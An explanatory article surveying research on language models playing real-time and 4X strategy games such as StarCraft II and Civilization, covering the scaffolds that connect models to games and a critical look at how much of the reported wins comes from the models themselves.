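# Language models playing StarCraft, Civilization and similar strategy games: tests of long-horizon planning against opponents

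## What kinds of game are these, and why test language models on them?

Large language models are the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They can play a computer strategy game if a program describes the game to them in words and turns their replies into moves, and researchers have set up many such matches since 2023. The games are of two kinds. In a real-time strategy (RTS) game, such as StarCraft II, its predecessor StarCraft: Brood War, or Red Alert, all sides gather resources, build and fight at once, and the clock does not stop while a player thinks. In a 4X or grand strategy game, each player runs an empire over hundreds of turns. "4X" stands for exploration, expansion, exploitation and extermination (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, *Vox Deorum*, 2025). The best-known series of this kind is Civilization, which has a free, open-source counterpart called Freeciv.

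### A match of StarCraft II

In a one-against-one match of StarCraft II, each player starts with a small base at a different point on the map. To win, a player has to collect minerals and a gas called vespene, put up buildings that produce units, raise an army, and destroy every building the opponent owns (Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues, *StarCraft II*, 2017). A match takes from a few minutes to an hour.

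The economy comes first because it funds everything else. Worker units mine minerals, which the player spends on more workers, a second base, research or soldiers. Minerals spent on soldiers in the third minute can't be spent on workers, so a player who attacks very early (a "rush") gives up later income for a chance of winning at once. If the rush fails, the opponent who bought workers will soon have the larger army. Vinyals and colleagues point out that the consequences of such early choices may not show until the armies meet, much later in the game.

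Each player sees only what is near their own units and buildings, a restriction called the fog of war. To see more, a player must scout by sending a unit to look. Scouting is useful only if the player then changes the plan in response. *Large Language Models Play StarCraft II* (Ma, Mi and colleagues, 2023) includes a log of a language model doing this five minutes into a match. Its opponent, playing the Zerg race, had put up a Roach Warren, the building needed to produce a ground unit called the Roach. The model inferred that an early attack might be coming and ordered cannons and shield batteries. A capable opponent who scouts those defences may switch to another plan, and the first player then has to scout again.

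These games have too many possibilities for any player to calculate them all. In *A Survey of Real-Time Strategy Game AI Research and Competition in StarCraft*, Ontañón, Synnaeve and colleagues calculated that 400 units on a map of 128 by 128 squares can be arranged in about 10^1685 ways, counting only their positions. The usual estimate for chess is about 10^50 positions. Brood War also advances 24 frames a second, so the situation can change every 42 milliseconds whether or not a player has acted.

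### A game of Civilization

A Civilization player starts with a few units on an unexplored map, founds a city, and uses its output to produce settlers, soldiers and libraries. Players take turns, so reaction speed doesn't matter. The game is difficult because it is long and there are many things to manage. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2024) count 87 technologies, 68 kinds of building and 52 kinds of unit in *CivRealm*, a test environment that runs on Freeciv. They estimate that the number of possible combinations of actions grows from about 10^4 at the start to as many as 10^166 later on. Chen and colleagues estimate that by the middle of a Civilization V game, one player may have some 10 cities and 50 units to direct. A full game takes a person several hours, sometimes days.

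There is also more than one way to win. *CivBench* (Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for Civilization VI, lists six: science, culture, domination, religion, diplomacy and score. A science victory takes steady research for most of the game, then a series of space projects, which need cities with enough industry to complete them. A player who neglected those cities on turn 80 will struggle to make up for it on turn 250. The player also has to keep enough troops to deter the neighbours and watch for a rival who is about to win by another route.

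In *SAGA*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) attribute the core difficulty to shared resources. Technology, government, diplomacy, city development, expansion and the military all draw on what the same cities produce, so investing in one leaves less for the others. Some moves are irreversible, and the only objective measure of success is a final score that arrives after hundreds of turns. Jin and colleagues argue that language-model agents that plan all six domains in a single answer overreact to an approaching army and neglect granaries and marketplaces, whose benefits come slowly but compound. A player who ignores the army may lose a city, so the difficulty is to meet the threat and still have a plan afterwards.

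### Why researchers chose these games

Many tests of language models consist of separate questions, but a strategy game requires a long series of decisions in which early choices limit later ones. Games also help show whether a model can apply what it knows. Its training text probably included strategy guides for Civilization, as Andrews and colleagues acknowledge, but each new game presents a situation that no guide describes, and much of it is hidden from the player.

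Vinyals and colleagues (2017) also gave practical reasons for using games: they have a clear measure of success and run the same way on anyone's computer. Their difficulty comes from designers who wanted to challenge people, so, the paper argues, a researcher cannot quietly tune the problem to suit an algorithm. Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2026), whose benchmark *RTSGAMEBENCH* uses the large-scale RTS game Beyond All Reason, add that these games exercise strategic reasoning, by which they mean deciding under uncertainty while coordinating with allies and adapting to opponents.

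Some researchers are interested in uses beyond the games themselves. Ontañón and colleagues treat RTS games as simplified versions of complex real environments, small enough to study but hard enough to be interesting. Military institutions are interested too. Li, Ni and colleagues (2025) built *LLM-PySC2*, an environment in which language models control StarCraft II units, and their conference slides list three of the first five authors as affiliated with China's National University of Defense Technology. That affiliation is not evidence that anyone has used the work to plan a real operation.

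### Who moves the units?

A language model produces only text, and the software that turns that text into play is called the scaffold. Some researchers, including Kim and colleagues, call it a harness. It includes the prompts that explain the rules, any memory of earlier turns, the tools the model uses to get information, and any scripts or helper agents that act on its replies. The executor carries out the model's general orders as individual unit moves. Researchers sometimes write the executor, but some games already contain one. In Beyond All Reason, for example, the engine selects targets and finds paths across the map.

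The division of labour usually follows a distinction StarCraft players make between macro (deciding what to build, research and attack) and micro (moving individual units, for instance pulling a wounded soldier out of range). Ontañón and colleagues estimate that a StarCraft player changes strategy about every three minutes, tactics about every thirty seconds, and the handling of single units about every second. A language model that needs several seconds for each reply can keep up with the changes in strategy, but it is too slow to handle single units unless the game pauses for it.

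Game-playing systems that leave the details to an executor predate language models. According to *Terra Nova* (2025), which presents an environment modelled on Civilization V, Amato and Shani built a system in 2010 that learned to play Civilization IV by choosing among four styles of play, while a pre-programmed controller did the rest. Current experiments divide the work in four main ways. Li and colleagues let the model command units directly. In TextStarCraft II, an environment built by Ma and colleagues, the model gives macro orders and scripts handle micro. Chen and colleagues use the model to replace only the strategy-setting part of the AI in Vox Populi, a player-made extension of Civilization V. In LLM Skirmish (2026), a tournament in a small RTS game, the model writes a program before the match and the program plays.

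| Way of playing | Example | What it leaves to the model | What other software does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering individual units | Li and colleagues, StarCraft II | Macro and micro: which unit acts, how and where | Translates the text into game commands |
| Issuing macro orders that scripts carry out | Ma and colleagues, StarCraft II | What to train, build and research, and other broad moves | Chooses exact placements and targets |
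| Setting priorities for the game's own AI | Chen and colleagues, Civilization V | The kind of victory to pursue, the next technology and policy, how aggressive to be, the stance towards rivals | Moves every unit, fights the battles, runs the cities |
| Writing a program that plays | LLM Skirmish, a small RTS game | The whole method of play, fixed before the match and open to revision between rounds | Runs the program; the model takes no part during the match |

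Some systems fall between rows. Kim and colleagues, for example, have the model sort its soldiers into groups and give each group a route, which puts their system between the first two. The row still matters a great deal when interpreting a result, because a model in the first row may lose despite a sound strategy if it executes it badly, while a model in the third row has competent software supporting it whatever it decides.

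### Opponents and ratings

A win is also hard to interpret without knowing who the opponent was. Most studies use the built-in AI, the rule-based opponent that ships with a game. StarCraft II's has ten levels, which Ma and colleagues list as Very Easy, Easy, Medium, Hard, Harder, Very Hard, Elite, Cheat Vision, Cheat Money and Cheat Insane. The last three cheat by getting extra resources or seeing more of the map than the rules allow. "Level 5" is therefore Harder, which plays fair, as do the two stronger levels above it, Very Hard and Elite. All ten levels follow handcrafted rules, and in 2017 Vinyals and colleagues warned that this makes their strategies narrow and easy to exploit. Built-in opponents in 4X games also often rely on bonuses that human players don't get.

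Where models play each other, researchers often report an Elo rating, a number fitted from match results so that the gap between two ratings gives the expected share of wins. If one player's rating exceeds another's by *d* points, the stronger player's expected share is

1/(1+10^(-d/400)).

Two players with equal Elo ratings are each expected to win half of their matches. In LLM Skirmish, where each model played 100 matches against four others, Claude Opus 4.5 finished on 1778 and GPT 5.2 on 1625; both are models from late 2025. The 153-point gap gives Claude Opus 4.5 an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(-153/400)), or about 0.71, so it should win about 71 of every 100 matches between the two. Only the gap between ratings is meaningful, and only within one pool of players, so a 1778 from this tournament can't be compared with a 1778 from another. A single rating also can't show a cycle in which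 A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Such cycles are common in StarCraft and were a central problem for the first system to master the game.

### AlphaStar and the language models

That system was AlphaStar, which Google's AI laboratory DeepMind presented in 2019. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe a neural network that learned in two stages. It first learned to predict the actions of people in recorded games, which alone put it above 84% of ranked human players. It then trained for 44 days by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with victory as the reward.

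An agent that trains against itself can cycle through strategies without improving. *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind's announcement of its system, gives the example of rock-paper-scissors, where an agent that favours rock gives way to one that plays paper, then scissors, then rock again. To avoid this, DeepMind trained its agents in a league. The main agents trained to beat everyone, while "exploiter" agents trained to expose weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole. The league produced almost 900 distinct players, and a main agent had to do well against old strategies as well as new ones.

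DeepMind then entered AlphaStar anonymously on Battle.net, the game's official online service, with a camera view like a person's and a cap of 22 actions per five seconds. The final version played 30 games with each of the three races, starting from the ratings an earlier version had earned in 60 games with each. It reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with all three, and placed above 99.8% of ranked players. Its opponents did not know whom they faced and could not study it, so, as Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge, the test did not measure how AlphaStar would fare against people who played it repeatedly and looked for its flaws. In a separate, simplified experiment on one map, they rated the Elite level of the game's built-in AI at 603 and a version of AlphaStar at 1540. By the Elo formula, that gap of 937 points means Elite should win fewer than one game in 200.

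AlphaStar practised only StarCraft II and needed a separate network for each race, whereas a general language model has usually had no practice at the game. It receives the rules and the current situation as text, draws on its general training, and can switch to Civilization when given a different prompt. Ma and colleagues, however, also trained some small models further on records of StarCraft II games. Learning a game from text has a precedent in 2011, when, as *Terra Nova* recounts, Branavan and colleagues combined search with the text of the Civilization II manual. A language model's generality is more than a convenience for Civilization, because no one had repeated AlphaStar's success there. Qi and colleagues tried both reinforcement learning and language models on full games of Freeciv, and neither made substantial progress.

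The language model has more breadth but is slower and less precise. It may also offer reasoning that a person can read. Ma and colleagues argue that their agent anticipates threats more sensibly than AlphaStar, which in one of their examples failed to prepare for a raid by flying units called Oracles. However, they compare selected moments from separate games, not a match between the two systems, so their evidence doesn't establish which one plans better in general.

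Planning is the right thing to test, since there is no need for a language model that clicks faster than AlphaStar. The tests measure whether a model can plan and sustain a conflict. It has to choose an aim, build the economy that the aim requires, keep an army strong enough to meet the danger, and find out what the opponent is doing. Two hundred turns later, it should still be pursuing the aim or have dropped it for a good reason.

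## How is StarCraft II turned into text for a language model?

How hard StarCraft II is for a language model depends a good deal on how much of the game's detail is kept in the text the model reads and the commands it can give. TextStarCraft II, which uses scripts to handle micro (the control of individual units), leaves out most of that detail. Two later environments restore much of it.

### What TextStarCraft II shows and accepts

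Ma and colleagues built TextStarCraft II on python-sc2, a library through which a program can read the state of a running match and send orders to it. The environment writes out the state in six categories:

- resources, including supply
- the player's own units, by type and number
- the player's own buildings
- construction and training in progress
- enemy units and buildings currently in view
- progress in research

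Supply limits how many units a player can have. Each unit uses some, and a player who runs out can't train more until another supply building is finished. For the Protoss, the race the model played in these tests, that building is the Pylon.

The description consists mostly of counts. In one logged example, it lists 15 Roaches and 5 Hydralisks in view but does not give their positions.

The orders are just as coarse. The model picks from a list of mostly macro actions, plus a few others such as sending a worker to scout. When it orders a Gateway, the building that produces Protoss ground troops, it doesn't specify where to build it.

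### The Chain of Summarization

Asking the model for a decision at every step would be slow and costly, so Ma and colleagues consult it only once every K steps, with a method they call the Chain of Summarization. They took the idea partly from frame skipping, the reinforcement learning practice of choosing a new action only every few frames.

1. A first summary shortens each raw observation o to its key facts: ô = S_SF(o). A language model can do this, but the experiments mostly relied on fixed rules, which are faster.
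2. A second summary merges the K shortened observations into one account of the period: σ = S_MF(ô₁, ô₂, …, ô_K).
3. The model reasons about that account in writing: v = CoT(σ). CoT stands for chain of thought, the technique of having a model write out intermediate steps before its answer. The prompt asks for an overview, the stage of the game, the state of the model's units, economy and technology, and the likely strategies of both sides. It then asks for suggestions and, last of all, for K decisions from the list of actions.
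4. An extractor program searches the text for those decisions: (a₁, a₂, …, a_K) = Ex(v). It looks for fixed text patterns and uses a similarity search for wording that departs from the list.
5. The K actions go into a queue. The game carries out one per step, and each step yields a new observation. After K steps the next cycle begins.

A match starts with no history to summarise, so the program fills the observation queue with K copies of the first observation. The published pseudocode never empties this queue, so if followed literally it would call the model at every step, but the accompanying text makes clear that this is not intended.

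In an invented example of a cycle, K is 5, the number of decisions in the replies that the paper prints. The Protoss player has two bases, 31 workers, four Zealots (melee troops) and two Stalkers (ranged troops), and a scout is watching the approach to the base.

| Game clock | Minerals | Gas | Supply used | Enemy in view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6:10 | 450 | 180 | 43 of 46 | nothing |
| 6:11 | 470 | 185 | 43 of 46 | nothing |
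| 6:12 | 495 | 190 | 43 of 46 | nothing |
| 6:13 | 515 | 195 | 43 of 46 | 6 Roaches |
| 6:14 | 540 | 200 | 43 of 46 | 8 Roaches |

The rules first remove empty entries from each observation. The merged account then shows, in effect, that minerals are piling up, only three supply remain, and eight Roaches have appeared. From this the model infers an attack and a coming supply shortage. It gives five orders: build a shield battery (which restores the shields of nearby units and buildings), train a Stalker, build a Pylon, build a Gateway, and train a worker. Together they cost 525 minerals and 50 gas and use all three remaining supply.

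The extractor puts the five orders in the queue, and scripts find a site for each building and a free Gateway for the Stalker. If the Roaches reach the base after the second order, the other three are still issued, including the one for a new Gateway that can't be ready in time, because the model can't intervene until the next cycle.

Another possible drawback of the method is that five orders per cycle may be too few to spend a late-game income. At 15:27 in one logged game, the player had 3,005 minerals and 4,872 gas unspent, enough to buy 24 Stalkers, with enough supply left for 16. The model's output described the economy as stable, with a good balance of minerals and gas, and ordered a Stalker, an Immortal (a heavier ground unit), a Gateway, a shield battery and a new base. The order limit may not fully explain the surplus, since the output didn't identify it as a problem.

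### What models of 2023 and 2024 achieved

Ma and colleagues tested each model in 20 games against the built-in AI at level 5 (Harder), which played Zerg. The larger commercial models used the full method without any training on the game. The small open models were trained further (fine-tuned) on logs of GPT-3.5's games, and they output orders without the written reasoning to reduce the computing power needed.

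| Model | Developer | Fine-tuned on the game? | Wins in 20 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | No | 12 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | OpenAI | No | 11 |
| Gemini Pro | Google | No | 5 |
| GLM-4 | Zhipu AI | No | 4 |
| Claude 2.1 | Anthropic | No | 3 |
| Qwen 7B | Alibaba | Yes | 9 |
| Qwen 1.8B | Alibaba | Yes | 8 |
| ChatGLM3 6B | Zhipu AI | Yes | 3 |
| Llama 2 7B | Meta | Yes | 1 |

A tenth model, Llama 2 70B without fine-tuning, could not produce usable commands. The paper's abstract says that most of the ten defeated level 5, which is true only if a single win is enough, as just two won more than half their games.

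Twenty games is also a small sample. Twelve wins is compatible with a true win rate from about 39% to 78% (a 95% confidence interval), so the results distinguish GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo from Claude 2.1 but not from each other. All these models are long out of date, and their scores now matter mainly as a baseline for later work.

Managing supply and technology well did not guarantee wins. Claude 2.1 won only three games, even though it spent less time stuck at its supply limit than GPT-3.5 Turbo (about 2% of the measured time against 8%) and completed nearly as much of the available technology (43% against 45%).

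GPT-3.5 Turbo's win rate depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. With a short prompt that asked only for an analysis of the situation, it won 25% of its games at level 3 and none at level 5. With a longer prompt that took it through economy, technology and suggestions before the decisions, it won every game at level 3, half at level 5 and 8% at level 6.

The fine-tuned models won mostly by massing Stalkers. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that these models lost strategic variety, and Qwen 1.8B completed only 21% of the available technology. Such a simple plan can beat an opponent that follows fixed rules, so eight or nine wins by a small model are weak evidence of planning.

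They also trained the small model on different sets of logged games and played 100 games with each version. Training on all of the logged games gave 28 wins, and training on only the won games gave 48. They then ranked the won games by how fully the player had used the available supply. Training on the top quarter gave 54 wins, while the bottom quarter gave 29, hardly better than using all of the logged games. The difference between 54 and 48 wins could be chance, but the difference between 54 and 28 is too large for that.

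The fine-tuned Qwen 1.8B also played ten games against each of four people, who played Zerg. It ran on a home computer and needed only 4 GB of graphics memory.

| Opponent | Matchmaking rating | Games the model won |
|---|---|---|
| Professional player | 5918 | 0 of 10 |
| Grandmaster | 5001 | 0 of 10 |
| Gold-league player | 2556 | 5 of 10 |
| Beginner | none | 10 of 10 |

The paper's claim that the model plays as well as Gold-level players is based on ten games against one person. Gold is the third-lowest of the game's seven leagues.

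In a separate test, expert players graded written answers about StarCraft II without knowing which model had written them. They ranked GPT-4 first, ahead of ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), Claude 2 and Google's Bard. The models handled the basics reasonably well but struggled with supply limits and the tech tree (the order in which buildings unlock one another), both of which come up constantly in a match.

Ma and colleagues say their environment is limited because it relies on scripts, has no visual input and supports only some of the races. Researchers still use it. EpicStar, the memory-equipped agent in *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (2026), works within the same high-level interface.

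### LLM-PySC2: coordinates, images and several agents

Li and colleagues built LLM-PySC2 to give the model the full range of commands. It turns the functions of PySC2, DeepMind's research interface to the game, into text actions, more than 100 for the Protoss alone. PySC2 has about 500 functions, and most need an extra argument, such as a point on the screen. To build a Gateway, for example, the model has to supply coordinates. To make one soldier attack, it has to give the identification numbers of the soldier and the target, and the environment converts the order into two game functions, one to select the soldier and one to attack.

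The descriptions are also more detailed, with the position and health of each nearby unit, facts about those units from a StarCraft wiki, and a report of any errors in the previous orders. The model can also receive images of the screen and the minimap (the small overview map), with added lines to help it read coordinates.

This is a lot for one model to handle in one reply, so Li and colleagues divide the work among several agents, each with its own prompt. A Commander deploys the army, a Developer runs the economy, research and training, and a Builder places the buildings. Up to ten combat groups each control certain types of unit. The agents coordinate by messaging each other in plain English. The environment sends requests to all of them at once, so adding agents doesn't lengthen the wait.

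LLM-PySC2 also has two easy modes that bring scripts back. "Easy control" removes the combat groups and lets the Commander order the whole army to attack, defend or retreat. "Easy build" removes the Builder and places buildings automatically. Li and colleagues switched off one mode at a time to see how much each contributed, a type of experiment called an ablation. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, in 12 games at each level of the built-in AI.

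| What the agents had to do themselves | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 | Level 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither unit control nor building placement | 100% | 100% | 92% | 50% | 42% | 8% | 0% |
| Unit control | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Building placement | 75% | 17% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With both easy modes on, the scores were close to those of GPT-3.5 Turbo in TextStarCraft II. The agents won no games at level 3 (Medium) when either mode was off.

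In the logs of one game, a combat group of two Zealots ran into 15 enemy fighting units, nine of them Stalkers. The Zealots should have retreated, but the model ordered them to attack a badly wounded Sentry behind the enemy's front line, and they died. The order was also malformed, because the model had put the enemy's identification number where its own unit's belonged. Elsewhere in the logs, another combat group sent melee ground troops after a flying unit they couldn't hit, and the Builder often chose dangerous or invalid sites.

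Messages between agents made some of these problems worse. Li and colleagues found that the agents padded their messages with irrelevant or false information and tended to trust whatever a teammate told them.

They also tested models on short battles with no economy. Each model fought each battle 20 times, except GPT-3.5 Turbo, which fought each one 50 times. Some of the battles came from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, an established test for reinforcement learning. In one of these, three Stalkers face three Zealots. Stalkers shoot from a distance and can step back before the Zealots reach them, but the models left them in place. None of the six models ever won this battle.

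Results varied far more on the battles that Li and colleagues designed themselves. In one battle, two Adepts (fast ranged units) have a minute to kill at least seven of the enemy's 12 workers. Claude 3 Haiku succeeded in 90% of attempts, GPT-4o in 80% and Llama 3.1 8B in 5%. In another, 12 Stalkers fight a force made up mainly of 15 Roaches, and no model won.

Small changes to a task could sharply lower the success rate. GPT-3.5 Turbo succeeded at the Adept raid in 58% of attempts, but in only 5% when the enemy had four Zerglings as extra guards. The paper also reports that reasoning models brought no significant improvement, but its evidence is one model, o1-mini, on two of the tasks.

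### SC2Arena: all three races and matches between agents

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *SC2Arena and StarEvolve* that both earlier environments leave out too much of the game. SC2Arena supports all three races and lets agents play each other. Shen, Wang and colleagues write that agents cannot play each other in TextStarCraft II, although Ma and colleagues list such a mode. In SC2Arena, the model gives its orders in JSON, a standard format for structured data. Each order names an action, the ID numbers of the units to carry it out and, where necessary, a target unit or position.

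A full list of units soon becomes long, and a model has trouble working out from it which units are near each other. To shorten the list, SC2Arena merges workers that are all mining into a single entry, so 17 of them take up one line. It also orders the list so that, starting from the main base, each unit is followed by its nearest neighbour. Shen and colleagues report that removing both measures significantly degrades play, but their figures don't support so strong a claim. The win rate of Qwen2.5-7B, a small Alibaba model, fell from 55% to 47%, and the second figure has a margin of 21 points either way.

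SC2Arena has seven metrics. Five describe the play:

- Elo rating, from matches between agents
- win rate
- average length of the games won
- share of the game spent at the supply limit
- resources spent per step

The other two describe the model's efficiency through the amount of text it processes per decision and the share of its decisions that the game can carry out. Every agent starts with an Elo rating of 1000 and gains 16 points for beating an equally rated opponent.

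These results are easy to misinterpret when compared with the earlier ones. Ma and colleagues also measure resources spent over time, but they treat a high figure as a sign of waste, whereas Shen and colleagues treat it as a sign of a healthy economy. The names of the difficulty levels also differ. SC2Arena calls level 6 Harder and level 7 VeryHard, while TextStarCraft II uses Harder for level 5. The level numbers probably match across the papers, since Shen and colleagues describe their two levels as the strongest that don't cheat.

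The baseline agent receives the description of the game and a list of expert tips, and has to produce its JSON orders in one go. With this setup, Qwen2.5-7B won only 1.67% of its games against level 7, or one in 60. The game could carry out only about 21% of its decisions.

Shen and colleagues also tested StarEvolve, the scaffold they built for SC2Arena, against agents with plain prompts. With plain prompts, DeepSeek-V3 was competitive in some match-ups even against a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, using StarEvolve. But each pair of agents played only five games per race, so one or two results could change the rankings.

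### What changes when the scripts go

The first effect is that a smaller share of orders work. TextStarCraft II only requires an order to resemble an item on a list, while SC2Arena requires it to name an existing unit that can do the job and a sensible target, and the player must have enough resources to carry it out.

The fighting also gets worse. When Li and colleagues handed unit control to the combat groups, the economy and army grew as before, but the win rate at level 3 fell from 92% to zero. The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of unit control, because the change also added more agents and more messages between them.

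Even the later environments keep some scripts. LLM-PySC2 finds a free building whenever the Developer orders a new unit. StarEvolve leaves mining to fixed rules, and its soldiers automatically attack the weakest enemy. The newest models in the three environments' papers date from spring 2025, so these results don't show how a late-2026 model would perform with full control. Full control was already possible without stronger models, though. In StarEvolve, which adds a planning step and checks each order before it reaches the game, the same Qwen2.5-7B won 55% of its games against level 7 without fine-tuning.

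## How much of the winning is done by the scaffold?

Six StarCraft II systems from 2025 and 2026, including StarEvolve, won more games through better scaffolds. The improved scaffolds added expert advice, records of earlier games, specially trained helper models, checks on the model's orders, or a forecast of the next few seconds. Higher win rates show that the whole systems play better, but not that the models plan better, because the added software may be making the decisions.

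### Expert advice in the prompt

The simplest change is to write more into the prompt. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-3.5 what amounts to a manual for playing Protoss against Zerg in TextStarCraft II, in *Hierarchical Expert Prompt for Large-Language-Model*. It describes two tactics and the buildings, research, troops and timings each requires. The first is to mass Zealots and Stalkers, and it applies only in the first eight minutes. The second, usually for later, is to build Carriers, which are expensive flying warships.

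The manual also ranks the tasks. A player with more than 16 workers needs two bases, one with more than 32 needs three, and similar thresholds apply to gas. When a base or gas building is due, the model has to order it and may add only workers and Pylons, so that soldiers don't use up the money. The model may not attack until its army takes up at least 110 supply and the player is using at least 190 of the maximum 200, and then it must attack immediately. The prompt ends with a worked example of a full analysis and the resulting orders.

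With this prompt, GPT-3.5 won all 12 games at level 4, nine of 12 at each of levels 5 and 6, and three of 12 at level 7 (Elite). These were the first wins over Elite in TextStarCraft II. Li, Lu and colleagues reported that the same model won none of 12 games at level 6 with the Chain of Summarization alone, while Ma and colleagues reported a win rate of 8%, which would be one in 12. The improvement at level 6 is too large to be due to chance on either figure. The Elite result is much less certain, since three wins in 12 are consistent with a true win rate anywhere from 9% to 53%.

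For the ablation, the researchers removed first the tactics and then the priority rules, and played three games at level 6 with each shortened prompt. Both versions lost. Without the tactics, the model collected gas but didn't spend it on Carriers, and without the priority rules, it had too little gas to build them. Three games per prompt is a very small sample, but each failure is consistent with the purpose of the missing part of the manual.

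GPT-3.5's nine wins in 12 games don't show how much the model itself contributed. A short program could apply the manual's worker thresholds, timings and attack rule directly. If it won as often, the credit would belong to the people who wrote the manual.

Qi, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Memory-Augmented State Machine Prompting*, borrowed from an older technique in game AI, the finite state machine. A program of this kind is always in one of a few named states, such as attacking or defending, and fixed conditions move it from one to another. The researchers wrote the states and conditions into the prompt in plain English and added a small memory:

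(sₜ, aₜ) ~ LLM(oₜ, Mₜ₋₁, prompt)

Mₜ = Update(Mₜ₋₁, sₜ)

At each decision, the model receives its memory and an observation of the game, and produces a strategic state and orders. The state then goes into the memory, so if the model chooses to defend, its next input includes that choice. The memory can also name a priority unit, which helps the model keep saving for better troops. Seven minutes into the game, 40% of the system's units were advanced types, compared with 20% of the baseline's.

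The experiments used DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model first released in late 2024, in LLM-PySC2 with both easy modes on. The system won every game at levels 1 to 5, 80% at level 6 and 60% at level 7, while the baseline won none at levels 6 and 7. The description of the experiments doesn't give the number of games, and these percentages could reflect as few as five games per level. Qi, Ni and colleagues also didn't test the state machine and the memory separately.

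### EpicStar and the five recorded wins

EpicStar, the system in *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning*, has a memory of whole games. Its designers, Yi Wu and Zhimin Hu, had a rule-based bot play 20 rounds against levels 6 and 7 and kept the records of five wins. These gave them 4,592 "episodes", each consisting of a time, an observation and the bot's action. EpicStar then plays as follows:

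1. It looks up the episodes recorded at exactly the current game time.
2. It ranks them by how closely their observations match the present one. Half the ranking depends on how many items differ and half on how many values differ.
3. It keeps the three closest episodes and takes the action from the first.
4. At set intervals, it also calls the language model. The model sees the present observation, up to four earlier ones and a description of the strategy in the retrieved episodes, and proposes three actions, which go into a queue.
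5. If the bot's recorded action is empty, and enough time has passed since the last queued action, EpicStar plays the next action from the queue. Otherwise it plays the bot's action.

The model's orders take effect only when the bot did nothing or the memory has no record for that time, so they never override the bot's actions.

Wu and Hu's main ablation removes step 4, which they call "exploration" and which is the only step in the published algorithm that calls the model. The description of the retrieved strategy, which they call contextual fusion, also drops out, because it is used only in the model's prompt. The remaining program looks up a bot's old moves and passes them to the scripts of TextStarCraft II. According to the algorithm, no language model takes part in the game, although Wu and Hu describe this version as relying solely on retrieved episodes for reasoning.

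They played 40 games with each version at each level, using GPT-4o-mini wherever a model was needed.

| Version | Level | Wins in 40 games | Win rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full EpicStar | 5 | 27 | 67.5% | 52% to 80% |
| Without contextual fusion | 5 | 26 | 65% | 50% to 78% |
| Without exploration (no model) | 5 | 24 | 60% | 45% to 74% |
| Full EpicStar | 6 | 12 | 30% | 18% to 45% |
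| Without contextual fusion | 6 | 5 | 12.5% | 5% to 26% |
| Without exploration (no model) | 6 | 7 | 17.5% | 9% to 32% |

The model added 7.5 percentage points at level 5 (95% interval −13 to +27) and 12.5 points at level 6 (−6 to +30). Pooling the two levels gives a gain of 10 points, with an interval from −5 to +25, so the model may have helped a lot or not at all. Wu and Hu would have needed about 640 games with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 7.5 points.

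The version without a model also did as well at level 5 as GPT-4 Turbo with the Chain of Summarization. It did slightly better than the full EpicStar with GPT-3.5, which won 57.5% at level 5 and 15% at level 6. Those gaps could easily be due to chance, but the results make it hard to credit the language model with most of the wins.

Some of the model's apparent contribution could come from having any fallback. If a game outlasts all five recorded wins, the lookup returns nothing, and the version without a model gives no further orders. A simple script that kept training soldiers at that point would be a fairer comparison. The bot's own win rate at levels 5 and 6 on the same maps would also be useful.

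Wu and Hu first presented EpicStar at a workshop in 2025, and the paper appeared as a preprint in August 2026. They tested four models from 2023 and 2024: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. The title's claim that language models are not good strategists is therefore based on old models, and is weak evidence about those of late 2026.

### Specialists trained on professional games

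Models can also be trained on recorded games. *Society of Mind Meets Real-Time Strategy* (Ahn, Kim and Choi, 2025) presents HIMA (Hierarchical Imitation Multi-Agent), a system in which three small models learned from replays of professional matches. The researchers sorted the replays for each race into three groups by the mix of units in the army, then fine-tuned a copy of Qwen-2 1.5B, a 2024 model, on each group. One model might favour air units and another ground troops.

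Each specialist proposes orders for the next three minutes and gives a reason. GPT-4o-mini, acting as planner, compares the proposals, resolves their conflicts, and sorts the result into immediate, short-term and long-term actions. If more than ten enemy units appear, HIMA discards the plan and starts again. The cycle runs only about 11 times in a 20-minute game.

Ahn and colleagues tested HIMA against the built-in AI, playing 50 games per level in each of the nine match-ups between races. As Protoss against Zerg, HIMA won 92% of games at level 5, 84% at level 6 and 82% at level 7. It won 68% at level 8, where the built-in AI starts to cheat, and 16% at level 10. HIMA also beat Hierarchical Expert Prompt in all ten of their games, with both sides playing Protoss.

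The ablation covers the Protoss–Zerg match-up, with 20 games per level for the first three versions and 50 for the last.

| Version | Level 5 | Level 6 | Level 7 | Level 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 7B model trained on Ma and colleagues' data | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One 7B model trained on professional games | 75% | 25% | 15% | 0% |
| The same model with the planner | 80% | 35% | 20% | 10% |
| Three 1.5B specialists with the planner | 92% | 84% | 82% | 68% |

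Without a planner, better training data raised the win rate at level 5 from 25% to 75%. Adding the planner to a single trained model made little difference, raising its wins at level 7 from three games in 20 to four. The large gain came from using three specialists instead of one. That gain may still be partly due to the planner, since it has nothing to choose between when there is only one proposal. Testing this would require running the three specialists with something much simpler in the planner's place, such as a random choice among their proposals.

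The planner depended heavily on its advisers. When Ahn and colleagues grouped the training games by opening strategy instead of by unit mix, HIMA won none of its matches at level 7. It won 40% when they grouped the games by how quickly players advanced their technology.

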